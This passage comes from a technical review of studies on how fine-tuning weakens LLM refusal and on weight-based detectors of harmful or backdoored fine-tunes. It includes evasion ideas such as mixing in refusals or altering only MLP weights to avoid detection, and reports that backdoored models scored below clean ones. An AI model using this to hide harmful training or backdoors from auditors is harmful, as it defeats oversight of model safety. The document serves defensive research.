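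A whole dataset can also be harmless. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, compared Dolly and Alpaca with ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations as answers. Llama-2-7B-chat had an ASR of 16% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 18% after Alpaca, but 0% after 15,000 ORCA examples and 0.2% after 50,000. ORCA resembled a public safety dataset slightly more than the others did, but it scored only 0.013 on a measure where 1 means identical structure, which Kim and colleagues consider too low to explain the difference in ASR.

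### Training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage people attribute to benign data. They varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples that the model processes together) and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches before changing the weights. Larger batches and more accumulation average out the peculiarities of individual examples, so the weights take a steadier path. Kim and colleagues allowed extra epochs where training was slower and compared the best result with ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly:

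| Model | AdvBench ASR, ordinary settings | AdvBench ASR, best settings | WildJailbreak ASR, ordinary settings | WildJailbreak ASR, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% |

Better settings lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests by 63% to 79%. At a 10% threshold, they moved Llama-2 back inside the basin, but Qwen and Phi stayed outside. They helped much less against the adversarial requests in WildJailbreak.

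The learning rate also affected whether longer training helped. At a rate of 0.00005, the ASR stayed high however many epochs Kim and colleagues used. At a lower rate, longer training reduced it from 15.6% to 8.6%.

It is less clear how much the gently trained models learned. Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench. After training on Dolly, Llama-2 scored 4.46 with ordinary settings and 4.89 with the best ones. But MT-Bench tests general conversation, which the aligned model could already do. Hsu and colleagues measured 6.31 for the same model before any fine-tuning. A model that had barely changed would therefore do well on this test and stay safe.

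Guo and colleagues' experiments show how much the training method matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, either changing all the weights or using LoRA:

| Training | ASR on HEx-PHI | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

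Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 steps, but it used the learning rate that Kim and colleagues found damaging. The model also lost much of its general knowledge. Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%, and the model's advantage over that fell by nearly a third after 100 examples and almost disappeared after 5,000. These runs are weak evidence of what a careful user's fine-tune would do. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that refusal can fail without a large loss of general knowledge, because the ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while the MMLU score fell by less than five points.

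More safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples and another on about 10,000, which lowered the ASR of both to 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR rose to 85.7% for the first version and 59.6% for the second.

Their settings may also explain why the choice of examples mattered less than in the DataShield experiments. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that He, Xia and Henderson's method ranked least like harmful data still produced an ASR of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that almost any benign data can break refusal. But Zhang and colleagues found 1,000 benign examples that did no damage under gentler LoRA training, so the evidence from Guo and colleagues applies mainly to aggressive training.

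LoRA delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. In the table above, the ASR after LoRA rose from 2.4% to 44.8% as the number of examples grew. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on random Dolly examples. The ASR on HarmBench was 13% with 1,000 examples (about 190 steps at their batch size) and 80% with 10,000 (about 1,900 steps).

Gradient clipping, which limits the size of unusually large gradients, gave mixed results. It lowered the ASR from 16% to 9.6% in Kim and colleagues' test on Llama-2, but only from 36.7% to 31.2% in Bach and colleagues' sequence of four tasks on Qwen2.5-7B. Both groups used a version of the Adam optimiser, which already scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so clipping may have added little.

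The prompt template also matters, as the VISAGE scores without a system prompt showed. Peng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing so that it would not affect their comparison.

Differences in settings may also explain why two of the freezing studies got such different results from training Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca. Kim and colleagues also found that ASR tended to be higher the further the weights were from the original model. A limit on distance could therefore catch some badly tuned benign runs, though not a very short harmful update like the one to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

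### Objective and outcome

These experiments fill all four cells of the table that crosses a fine-tune's objective with its outcome:

| | Refusal holds on the safety test | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful fine-tune** | Llama-2 on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples: ASR 0.2% | Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples: ASR 95% |
| | Llama-2 on ten obedience examples, best settings: ASR 0% | Llama-2 on ten obedience examples, ordinary settings: ASR 46% |
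| **Benign fine-tune** | Llama-2 on 50,000 ORCA examples: ASR 0.2% | Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 Dolly examples: ASR 80% |
| | Llama-2 on Dolly, best settings: ASR 4.6% | Llama-2 on Dolly, ordinary settings: ASR 16% |

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 twice on the obedience examples, which Qi and colleagues wrote to teach a model to carry out any order. Both runs used the same examples and objective, but the training settings determined whether the model ended up inside or outside the basin.

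A model outside the basin has become unsafe, whatever its training data, and anyone who wants to use it should know that. But its position is weak evidence of why it left. Suppose again that a website hosts 1,000 benign fine-tunes and 10 harmful ones, and that the benign ones resemble the 16 that Seth and colleagues trained. A test that flagged every model whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 10 points would flag about 690 benign fine-tunes. Even if it caught all 10 harmful ones, only about one flagged model in 70 would be harmful. Real uploads may differ from these 16, but the share of flagged models that are harmful would stay low unless far fewer benign fine-tunes had refusal rates that fell this far.

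A fine-tune that stays inside the basin isn't necessarily safe either. A model given the mixed training that Peng and colleagues tried passes the usual safety test, and so does a model with a triggered backdoor. Even a well-meant fine-tune can be unsafe in ways that general tests don't cover. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general safety tests fell by only 4 points. But it refused none of the adversarial prompts about fair lending, and 96% of its answers to them used attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision.

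## Does overlap with the safety-critical region predict damage?

Checking whether a model is inside the safety basin requires a safety test, which already shows whether the model is safe. The basin can therefore help a weights-only test only if a number computed from the weight update predicts the safety test's result. Neither the length of the update nor the share of it that lies in the alignment subspace does this. Ponkshe and colleagues found that this share was the same after fine-tuning on mathematics as after fine-tuning on unsafe answers. Springer and colleagues propose a more direct candidate, the overlap score, which uses the Fisher information matrix to estimate how strongly an update affects a model's safe answers. This follows their theory that damage comes from movement in the most sensitive directions.

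### How the overlap score works

Springer and colleagues took 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers. For each answer, they calculated the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the aligned model's weights, one matrix at a time. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has a gradient g with 4.2 million entries, so its full Fisher matrix would have 4.2 million rows and columns. To avoid building it, they multiplied each gradient by a fixed matrix R of random signs, which reduced it to 4,096 numbers. They did the same to the weight update, written as one long list:

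```
F = average over the 100 answers of (R g)(R g)ᵀ

overlap score = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW)
```

Apart from errors caused by R, this is the same as

```
overlap score ≈ average over the 100 answers of (g · ΔW)²
```

The dot product g · ΔW estimates how much the update changes the log-probability of one safe answer. The score is therefore the average squared change.

Suppose a model has two weights, and two safe answers have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). F then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two updates of equal length get very different scores:

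| Update | Estimated change, first answer | Estimated change, second answer | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Doubling an update quadruples its score, because the formula doesn't correct for length.

The score can detect attacks that a list of weights found by removal would miss. In the earlier example of a model with one weight for its "refuse" signal and another for its "comply" signal, removal identified only the first. The probability of refusing depends equally on both, so their gradients are equally large. The score would therefore still be high if an attacker froze the first weight and raised the second.

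An auditor can calculate F once from the aligned model and then needs only ΔW for each fine-tune. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before anyone sees a safety failure. An auditor can't use it to warn a user before training, though, because ΔW doesn't exist until the model has been fine-tuned.

The random projection adds noise of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, to the cosine between two lists, while two unrelated lists of 4.2 million numbers typically have a cosine of only 0.0005. Squaring makes these errors positive, so they don't cancel out. An update with no real overlap therefore still gets a positive score, which grows with the square of the update's length. The score doesn't require this projection, since the 100 dot products can be calculated from the full gradients. Doing so would show how much of the published result is noise.

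### Seven datasets

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Three were benign: dialogue summaries, random Alpaca examples and school mathematics. A fourth, "Alpaca top 100", contained ordinary Alpaca examples that He, Xia and Henderson had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Two others taught bad financial or medical advice, and the last paired openly harmful requests with answers that complied. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

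| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
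| Harmful requests and answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the benign datasets had much lower scores. The exception was the Alpaca top 100, which raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models but had an overlap score that was not clearly distinct from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that this might be due to noise from the random projection or to the variety of tasks in Alpaca. Varied examples might pull the weights in different directions, so that their effects partly cancel out, but random Alpaca examples are varied too. The paper tests neither explanation.

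The table contains another probable failure of the overlap score, which the paper doesn't discuss. Full fine-tuning on school mathematics raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, nearly as much as the Alpaca top 100 did. If mathematics had a low overlap score, as the paper says benign datasets generally did, the score didn't predict this damage either.

In both cases, the training answers were harmless but the outcome was unsafe. The three datasets with clearly higher scores all taught harmful behaviour. The score may therefore reflect what the answers teach more than how much refusal the model loses. If so, the score would be useful for detecting harmful training, but three harmful datasets are too few to establish this.

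Springer and colleagues plot the scores layer by layer but give no threshold or AUROC. They group the datasets into four damaging and three benign, which makes 12 damaging-benign pairs per model. A score that ranked three of the damaging datasets above all the benign ones and did no better than chance on the fourth would have an AUROC of about 0.88. One more misplaced dataset could change that figure considerably.

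Training was also fairly aggressive, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for Qwen and 0.00005 for Llama. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, even the lower rate kept the attack success rate high. Gentler training might produce smaller differences in both harmfulness and overlap.

### Why the score fails under LoRA

After LoRA fine-tuning, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues attribute this to "intruder dimensions", a term from *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). That paper compares the main singular directions of each weight matrix before and after training. LoRA can add strong new directions that are almost orthogonal to all the original ones, whereas full fine-tuning makes small changes to the existing ones. The new directions grow and turn as training continues. Springer and colleagues suggest that they change which directions matter most, making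 a Fisher matrix calculated before training unreliable.

*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) makes this idea easier to test by deriving a formula for how strong a LoRA update must be before an intruder appears in a given matrix. The formula uses the singular values of the original matrix and the strength of the update's leading direction. Across 18 LoRA fine-tunes, it separated layers with intruders from layers without them with a mean AUROC of 0.89. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over many directions and stays far below the threshold. Springer and colleagues could use the formula to check whether their score works better in the layers of their LoRA models that have no intruders.

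However, the Fisher matrix also becomes outdated during full fine-tuning, where the score did better. Guo and colleagues measured the largest value of the Fisher matrix, which they call sharpness, in each part of Llama-3.1-8B. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last MLP, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Sharpness for refusals fell in the middle layers.

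Guo and colleagues see this increase as a cause of lost refusal, but it could also be a result. They used fixed refusal texts to calculate the gradients, and the gradient for a text is small when the model already considers that text almost certain. Suppose that a model refuses with probability p and that a single number z sets the odds, so p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The squared gradient of log p is then (1 − p)²:

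| Probability of refusal | Squared gradient for a fixed refusal, (1 − p)² | Fisher information, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Losing refusal would raise the first measure 2,500-fold, but it would raise the true Fisher information, which averages over the answers the model would give, only about 25-fold. The same effect may help explain why extra safety training lowered sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers, because Guo and colleagues measured sharpness on refusals from their safety training set, to which the trained model would have assigned a very high probability.

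Springer and colleagues also suggest that LoRA strengthens the curvature effect in their theory, so predicting damage would require the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. This is less convincing, because the score uses the finished update ΔW, which already includes any movement into a sensitive direction that curvature caused during training.

Noise from the random projection could be another reason. LoRA usually starts with a random matrix A and sets B to zero, so the first updates keep only the part of the gradient that lies along A's rows. The LoRA updates in this experiment had rank 64, and in a matrix with 2,048 inputs, 64 random rows capture about 3% of a gradient's squared length on average. The updates therefore line up less closely with the safety gradients, while the projection error stays the same size. Calculating the score without the projection would test this too.

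### Better and worse look the same

The overlap score squares each estimated change, so an update and its opposite get the same score. In the example with two weights, the update (1, 0) raises the log-probability of both safe answers by about 3, and (−1, 0) lowers both by about 3, but each update scores 9. An update that strengthens refusal can therefore score as high as one that weakens it.

This problem doesn't arise in the theory behind the score, which assumes that the aligned model is already ideal. Under that assumption, no update could make the model safer, and any change to its safe answers would count as damage.

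Fine-tuning can make a model safer, as it did when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on carefully chosen Dolly examples. Training a model on more refusals moves its weights along the gradients of safe answers, which are the directions that count most in the overlap score. None of the seven datasets in the test was meant to make a model safer. Adding a set of refusals would be an easy way to check whether the score also rises when training improves safety.

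One could keep the sign by averaging the dot products without squaring them, which gives −3 for the harmful update in the example and +3 for its opposite. This estimate is reliable only for small updates. In the model that refuses with probability p, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.5 reduces the log-probability of a refusal by 0.68. The gradient at the start predicts a drop of only 0.05, because the log-probability is nearly flat there.

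Xiao Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, keep the sign in a different way. They trained one copy of a model to prefer safe answers and another to give unsafe ones, and took the resulting weight changes as the "safety" and "danger" directions. They then tracked three models during benign LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction but hardly at all along the safety direction.

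How far the weights moved was a poor guide to the damage. As Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its position along the danger direction rose from 0 to about 6, while its safety score, on a scale where higher is safer, fell only from 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, yet the safety score dropped below 1. The danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction came from DPO, a different training method, so the danger direction may also capture effects that any supervised fine-tuning has. A third direction from a harmless supervised fine-tune would have helped separate these effects.

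Xiao Wang and colleagues mainly use the two directions to rank training examples by the small update that each would cause. To test the ranking, they divided Dolly examples into five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each group. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards:

| Ranking method | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
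| Danger minus safety | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Danger direction only | 68% | 21% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Safety direction only | 27% | 12% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Danger minus safety, without correcting for length | 13% | 32% | 41% | 17% | 1% |

The danger direction accounted for most of the ranking's success. The ranking failed without a correction for the size of each update, because examples with short answers then tended to score higher whether or not they did more damage. The overlap score also lacks this correction, although it applies to whole fine-tunes rather than single examples.

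### Similar updates with different effects

Experiments in *Safety Offset Learning* suggest that the part of an update that weakens refusal can be small compared with what it shares with ordinary training. Jesson Wang and colleagues compared four LoRA updates to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 25 training steps. One came from data with no harmful content that nevertheless weakens refusal, and another from a matched benign dataset. The other two came from public collections of harmful examples, labelled A and B here. The table gives the cosine similarity between updates in the attention value matrices:

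| Updates compared | All weights | Selected 5% of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging and matched benign | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Damaging and harmful A | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Matched benign and harmful A | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Damaging and harmful B | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Matched benign and harmful B | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Harmful A and harmful B | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Across all the weights, the damaging update resembled its benign counterpart far more than it resembled either harmful update. The benign update was also slightly closer to harmful update B than harmful update A was, so a test that flagged A for its closeness to B would also flag the benign update.

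The selected 5% are the weights at which the damaging and matched benign updates differed most. At these weights, the damaging update was somewhat closer to the harmful ones, by 0.09 for A and 0.03 for B. Jesson Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the damaging update partly shares a direction with harmful training. The differences are small, and they report no range over repeated runs.

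The cosine drops from 0.62 to −0.06 partly because the weights were selected for having the largest differences between the two updates. This favours weights that the updates moved in opposite directions, which lowers the cosine. For example, if the updates change one weight by 0.5 and 0.4, and another by 0.3 and −0.3, the differences are 0.1 and 0.6, so the second weight is favoured.

An auditor would find it hard to select the same weights, because this requires a benign run that matches the suspect one, and the training data behind a downloaded model are often unknown. All four runs also started from the same random LoRA matrices, which tends to make their updates more alike. Models from different users normally start from different matrices, so the similarities between their updates would probably be lower and any differences harder to detect.

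## Can comparison with known harmful updates separate the two?

An auditor with a copy of the aligned model can fine-tune it on harmful and harmless data, then check which of the resulting weight updates an unknown update resembles more. This method doesn't require a list of safety-critical weights or a map of the safety basin. In controlled experiments, it has separated harmful from benign training much better than update length or subspace overlap. But the experiments did not separately examine benign fine-tunes that weaken refusal, so it is still unclear whether the method could distinguish a careless user from an attacker.

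### How TRACE scores an update

Bao and colleagues call their version of this method TRACE. They fine-tune the aligned model many times on each of three kinds of data: harmful requests with answers that comply, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary chat, mathematics and code. They average the updates from each kind to get three prototypes, μ_C for compliance, μ_S for refusal and μ_B for benign training. The average of μ_S and μ_B is the non-harmful prototype, μ_N.

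To score an unknown update, they find the mixture of μ_C and μ_N that comes closest to it:

```
choose a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 to minimise  ‖ΔW − a μ_C − b μ_N‖²

s_H = a / (a + b)
```

A score of 1 means that the best mixture contains only the harmful prototype, and 0 means that it contains none of it. Suppose an update has just three entries, and the prototypes are μ_C = (3, 1, 0) and μ_N = (3, −1, 0):

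| Unknown update | a | b | s_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| (9, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (3, −0.5, 4) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (3, −2, 0) | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The update (9, 1, 0) is twice as long as (4.5, 0.5, 0) but gets the same score, whereas doubling an update quadruples its overlap score. The 4 in the third row has no effect because both prototypes are zero in that position. An exact fit to (3, −2, 0) would need a negative amount of the harmful prototype, which the method does not allow.

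The calculation uses only inner products, which multiply the matching entries of two updates and add the results. Inner products keep the sign, so TRACE can distinguish an update from its opposite. The references also take fairly little compute to produce. Four fine-tunes of each kind were enough for two of the models tested and eight for the other two, so an auditor would need 12 to 24 short training runs per aligned model.

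### Harmful answers or harmful requests?

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They trained each with LoRA on 100 examples for 100 steps, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. Ten runs at each of 19 shares gave 190 fine-tuned models per original model, or 760 in total. Spearman's rank correlation between s_H and the harmful share was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order.

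In a later test on Qwen3-14B, the score averaged 0.10 when none of the examples were harmful and 0.85 when all of them were, so it is not an estimate of the share of harmful examples.

A larger share of harmful examples also means more harmful requests, so s_H might have reflected the requests alone. To test this, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same requests and benign examples, in the same order and with the same random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other learned to refuse them. As the number of harmful requests grew, s_H rose in the models that learned to comply and generally fell in those that learned to refuse, so it depends on what the answers teach the model to do.

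Another control was less conclusive. At a fixed harmful share, using four times as many examples changed s_H by less than 0.02 on average. This separates the effect of the harmful share from that of the number of different harmful examples, but not from that of total exposure, because every run had 100 steps of 16 examples. At a 20% share, the model trained on a harmful example about 320 times, counting repeats, whether the dataset had 50 examples or 200. Bao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the score follows the composition of the data rather than the total exposure to harmful examples.

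They then measured how well several scores separate harmful training from other training. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four models:

| Score | Same data sources as references | Matched refusals | Different harmful dataset | Newly written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Length of the update | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Singular-value statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
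| Subspace overlap | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CANARY (compares internal states) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

TRACE's ranking also held up with different learning rates, training lengths and LoRA ranks, and in Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights. Checking an evenly spaced quarter of the layers still gave correlations of at least 0.968. The signal is therefore spread through the model, and the method would work even if refusal didn't depend on a few critical weights.

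References made with LoRA could also rank fully fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even though the direction from non-harmful to harmful training was almost orthogonal between the two methods in three of the four models. The cosines in those three were 0.003 to 0.006, compared with 0.95 in OLMo. These small values are still much larger than the 0.00004 typical of two random directions among the roughly 700 million weights that TRACE checks. A small shared component can be enough to rank models if it is consistent, but a threshold chosen for LoRA models might not suit fully fine-tuned ones.

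### Small shares of harmful data

TRACE had its lowest AUROC, 0.91, on models trained on the same data sources as its references, which should have been the easiest test. Bao and colleagues don't explain this, but their results for different harmful shares suggest a reason:

| Harmful share of the training data | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC against benign training | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
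| AUROC against matched refusals | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The tests with a different harmful dataset and with newly written data started at a share of 5%, where nearly every harmful fine-tune is easy to recognise. The test with the same sources probably included the 1% and 2% mixtures, since averaging the first row over all the shares, weighted by the number of models at each, gives about 0.93, close to the reported 0.91. The matched test was easier at low shares because refusal training lowers the score, which widens the gap.

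In a dataset of 100 examples, 1% is a single harmful example, so missing it may not matter much. But in the larger runs of 10,000 examples, 1% was 100 harmful examples, and training Llama to comply with those requests instead of refusing them raised its attack success rate (ASR) by 38 percentage points and its s_H by 0.26. In Qwen, the differences were 11.5 points and 0.06. For each model, the run trained to comply had the higher s_H in all three pairs, but a gap as small as Qwen's would be hard to use without a matched run for comparison.

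### Benign fine-tunes that weaken refusal

Across 300 models saved at different points in benign, refusal and harmful training, the correlation between s_H and ASR ranged from 0.72 for Mistral to 0.93 for Llama. Harmful training raises both s_H and ASR, so combining the three groups produces a correlation even if s_H is a poor measure of damage within any one group. After Bao and colleagues adjusted for the kind and length of training, the correlation fell to 0.52 for Llama, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.30 for OLMo and −0.18 for Mistral.

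The decisive case for a detector is a benign fine-tune that raises ASR, but they did not test such models as a separate group. Their benign data were chat, school mathematics and code, and other studies found that fine-tuning on school mathematics often does little damage. For the 10,000-example runs, they used a public mixture of instruction data with the safety and open-ended chat sources removed. Yet Guo and colleagues, among others, found that benign fine-tunes often do raise ASR.

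Existing evidence doesn't settle how TRACE would score these models. Xiao Wang and colleagues found that benign training on Dolly moved Qwen3-8B steadily along a "danger" direction. One version of that direction came from BeaverTails, which also supplied some of TRACE's harmful examples, so a Dolly update would probably have a positive inner product with μ_C. But because both prototypes come from supervised fine-tuning, its inner product with μ_N might be just as large, which would keep s_H low. A low score also seems likely because Jesson Wang and colleagues found that a damaging update without harmful content looked far more like ordinary benign training than like harmful training.

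The experiment would be easy to run on two of Zhang and colleagues' fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, which used the same settings but different Dolly examples. One model lost most of its refusals, while the other kept them. If TRACE gave both models low scores, it would be detecting the training objective and missing the damage. If it gave the unsafe model a high score, it would flag a well-meaning user as well as attackers.

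The comparison is also untested on harmful training that leaves refusal intact, such as the even mix of harmful and safe examples that Peng and colleagues used on Llama-2. Bao and colleagues mixed benign examples with either harmful answers or refusals, but they don't describe mixing harmful answers with refusals. Adding refusals should lower s_H because the non-harmful prototype contains them, so an attacker might add them to hide harmful training.

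A simpler way to evade the standard version is to change only the MLPs. Such an update would score 0 because this version checks only the query and value matrices. References that cover every matrix would close this gap.

### Why overlapping subspaces don't rule this out

Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates shared more directions with each other than with the reversed alignment update. This seems hard to reconcile with an AUROC near 1, but two updates can share all their directions and still differ in how they combine them. Put the first two entries of each invented prototype on the diagonal of a small matrix:

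```
 harmful         non-harmful

 3   0            3   0
 0   1            0  -1
```

The two matrices have the same singular directions and the same singular values, 3 and 1. Their subspaces overlap completely, and both have 90% of their energy along the first direction. No measure based only on these properties can distinguish them. TRACE gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 0 because the inner product depends on the minus sign.

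The subspace-overlap row in the AUROC table is some evidence that this happens in real models. For that test, Bao and colleagues kept TRACE's references and fit but replaced the inner product with the squared overlap between the input directions of two updates, which ignores signs and the strength of each direction. On the matched pairs, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.57.

The drop may have another cause besides losing the signs. A rank-8 LoRA update BA has at most eight input directions. These are combinations of the rows of A, which usually starts out random, so the overlap between two updates may mostly reflect their random starting points. A fairer test would also compare output directions, which Ponkshe and colleagues used for their projections.

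### The length of the update

With equal training settings, purely harmful training tends to produce longer updates than benign training. A plausible reason is that an aligned model assigns very low probability to compliant answers to harmful requests, so its weights have further to move. Update length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.96 when all the training examples were harmful, but only 0.67 when 10% were and 0.50 when 1% were.

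Update length is even less useful because an auditor usually doesn't know the training settings. Updates grew with training time in benign, refusal and harmful runs, so a long benign run can produce a longer update than a short attack, as happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Backdoors

TRACE did badly on backdoored models, which Bao and colleagues trained to give toxic answers whenever a request contained a particular trigger word. In a check with half the examples poisoned, the attack worked at least 99.7% of the time with the trigger, and at most 0.5% of answers were toxic without it. TRACE's AUROC for separating backdoored from clean models was 0.232, so clean models usually scored higher. When a quarter or more of the training examples were poisoned, every backdoored model scored below every clean version of the same model.

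Adding a prototype made from 24 backdoored fine-tunes of each model raised the average AUROC to 0.721, ranging from 0.56 for OLMo to 0.99 for Qwen. With eight backdoored references, the AUROC was only about 0.35. The references and test models used the same backdoor dataset and trigger, so a new kind of backdoor would probably be harder to find. Adding the prototype also lowered TRACE's AUROC on its original task, from 1.00 to 0.95 on newly written data.

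Other detectors have separated backdoored from clean LoRA updates perfectly, but in narrower tests. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) described the update to each of four attention matrices in one layer by five numbers: its largest singular value, its length, two measures of how concentrated its singular values are, and a measure of how many extreme entries it has. They trained a separate classifier for each of three models on 400 benign and 100 backdoored updates. Each classifier correctly labelled 50 new benign and 50 new backdoored updates. But the training and test backdoors used the same two triggers, so the result shows only that the classifiers recognise backdoors with triggers they were trained on.

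The usefulness of update length varied widely between these studies. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple length statistics separated the backdoored from the clean updates of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that length was one of their weakest features, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61. For the backdoors that TRACE missed, length did no better than chance at any share of poisoned examples, and its AUROC was 0.125 when half the examples were poisoned. A length threshold that works in one collection of updates could fail or even give reversed results in another.

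*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* describes a method that needs only clean references. A script finds which words a weight update makes the model more likely to write, compares the result with 22 to 30 clean fine-tunes, and prints a one-page summary. GPT-6 Astra then reads the summary and a short description of what the fine-tune was meant to do. The test backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, correctly describing the change in all 40, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the researcher removed the rows that showed the new address, the method flagged none of the 47 backdoored models.

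However, it found none of the 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address, and none of the 48 backdoored LoRA updates. The most informative part of the page comes from the last MLP, which those LoRA updates did not change. When the same reviewer was instead given the changes in the model's word probabilities on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. This required running the model but not knowing the trigger.

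### Updates made by a different training method

A detector can also pick up differences in training method instead of training objective. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) trained 38 LoRA updates for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten "healthy" ones came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Others came from DPO with reversed preferences, which taught the model to prefer the more harmful answer in one group and the less helpful answer in another. A classifier used the length of each update, the shape of its singular values, and the angles between its singular directions and those of an average healthy update.

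The classifier separated healthy from altered updates with an AUROC of 1.00. But no healthy update came from DPO and no altered one came from supervised fine-tuning, so it may have recognised only the training method. The comparison between the two DPO groups avoids this problem, and its AUROC was also 1.00. However, its test set had only five updates, three from one group and two from the other, and random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The updates within each DPO group were also made with the same settings and random seed, and differed only in the number of training steps. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise those particular runs without learning anything general about harmful training.

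Paul also found, without using labels, that the main axis of variation among the DPO updates separated the two groups perfectly and was unrelated to the length of training. This further supports the result, but the evidence still covers only one model and one source of preference data.

The results again show a difference between what an update was trained to do and how harmful the model became. The classifier was almost certain that both DPO groups were altered, but the average ASR was 27% after training on harmful preferences and only 15% after training on unhelpful ones, compared with 11% for the healthy updates. Across the 24 healthy and DPO updates, the classifier's score correlated with ASR at 0.72, mainly because the healthy updates were low on both.

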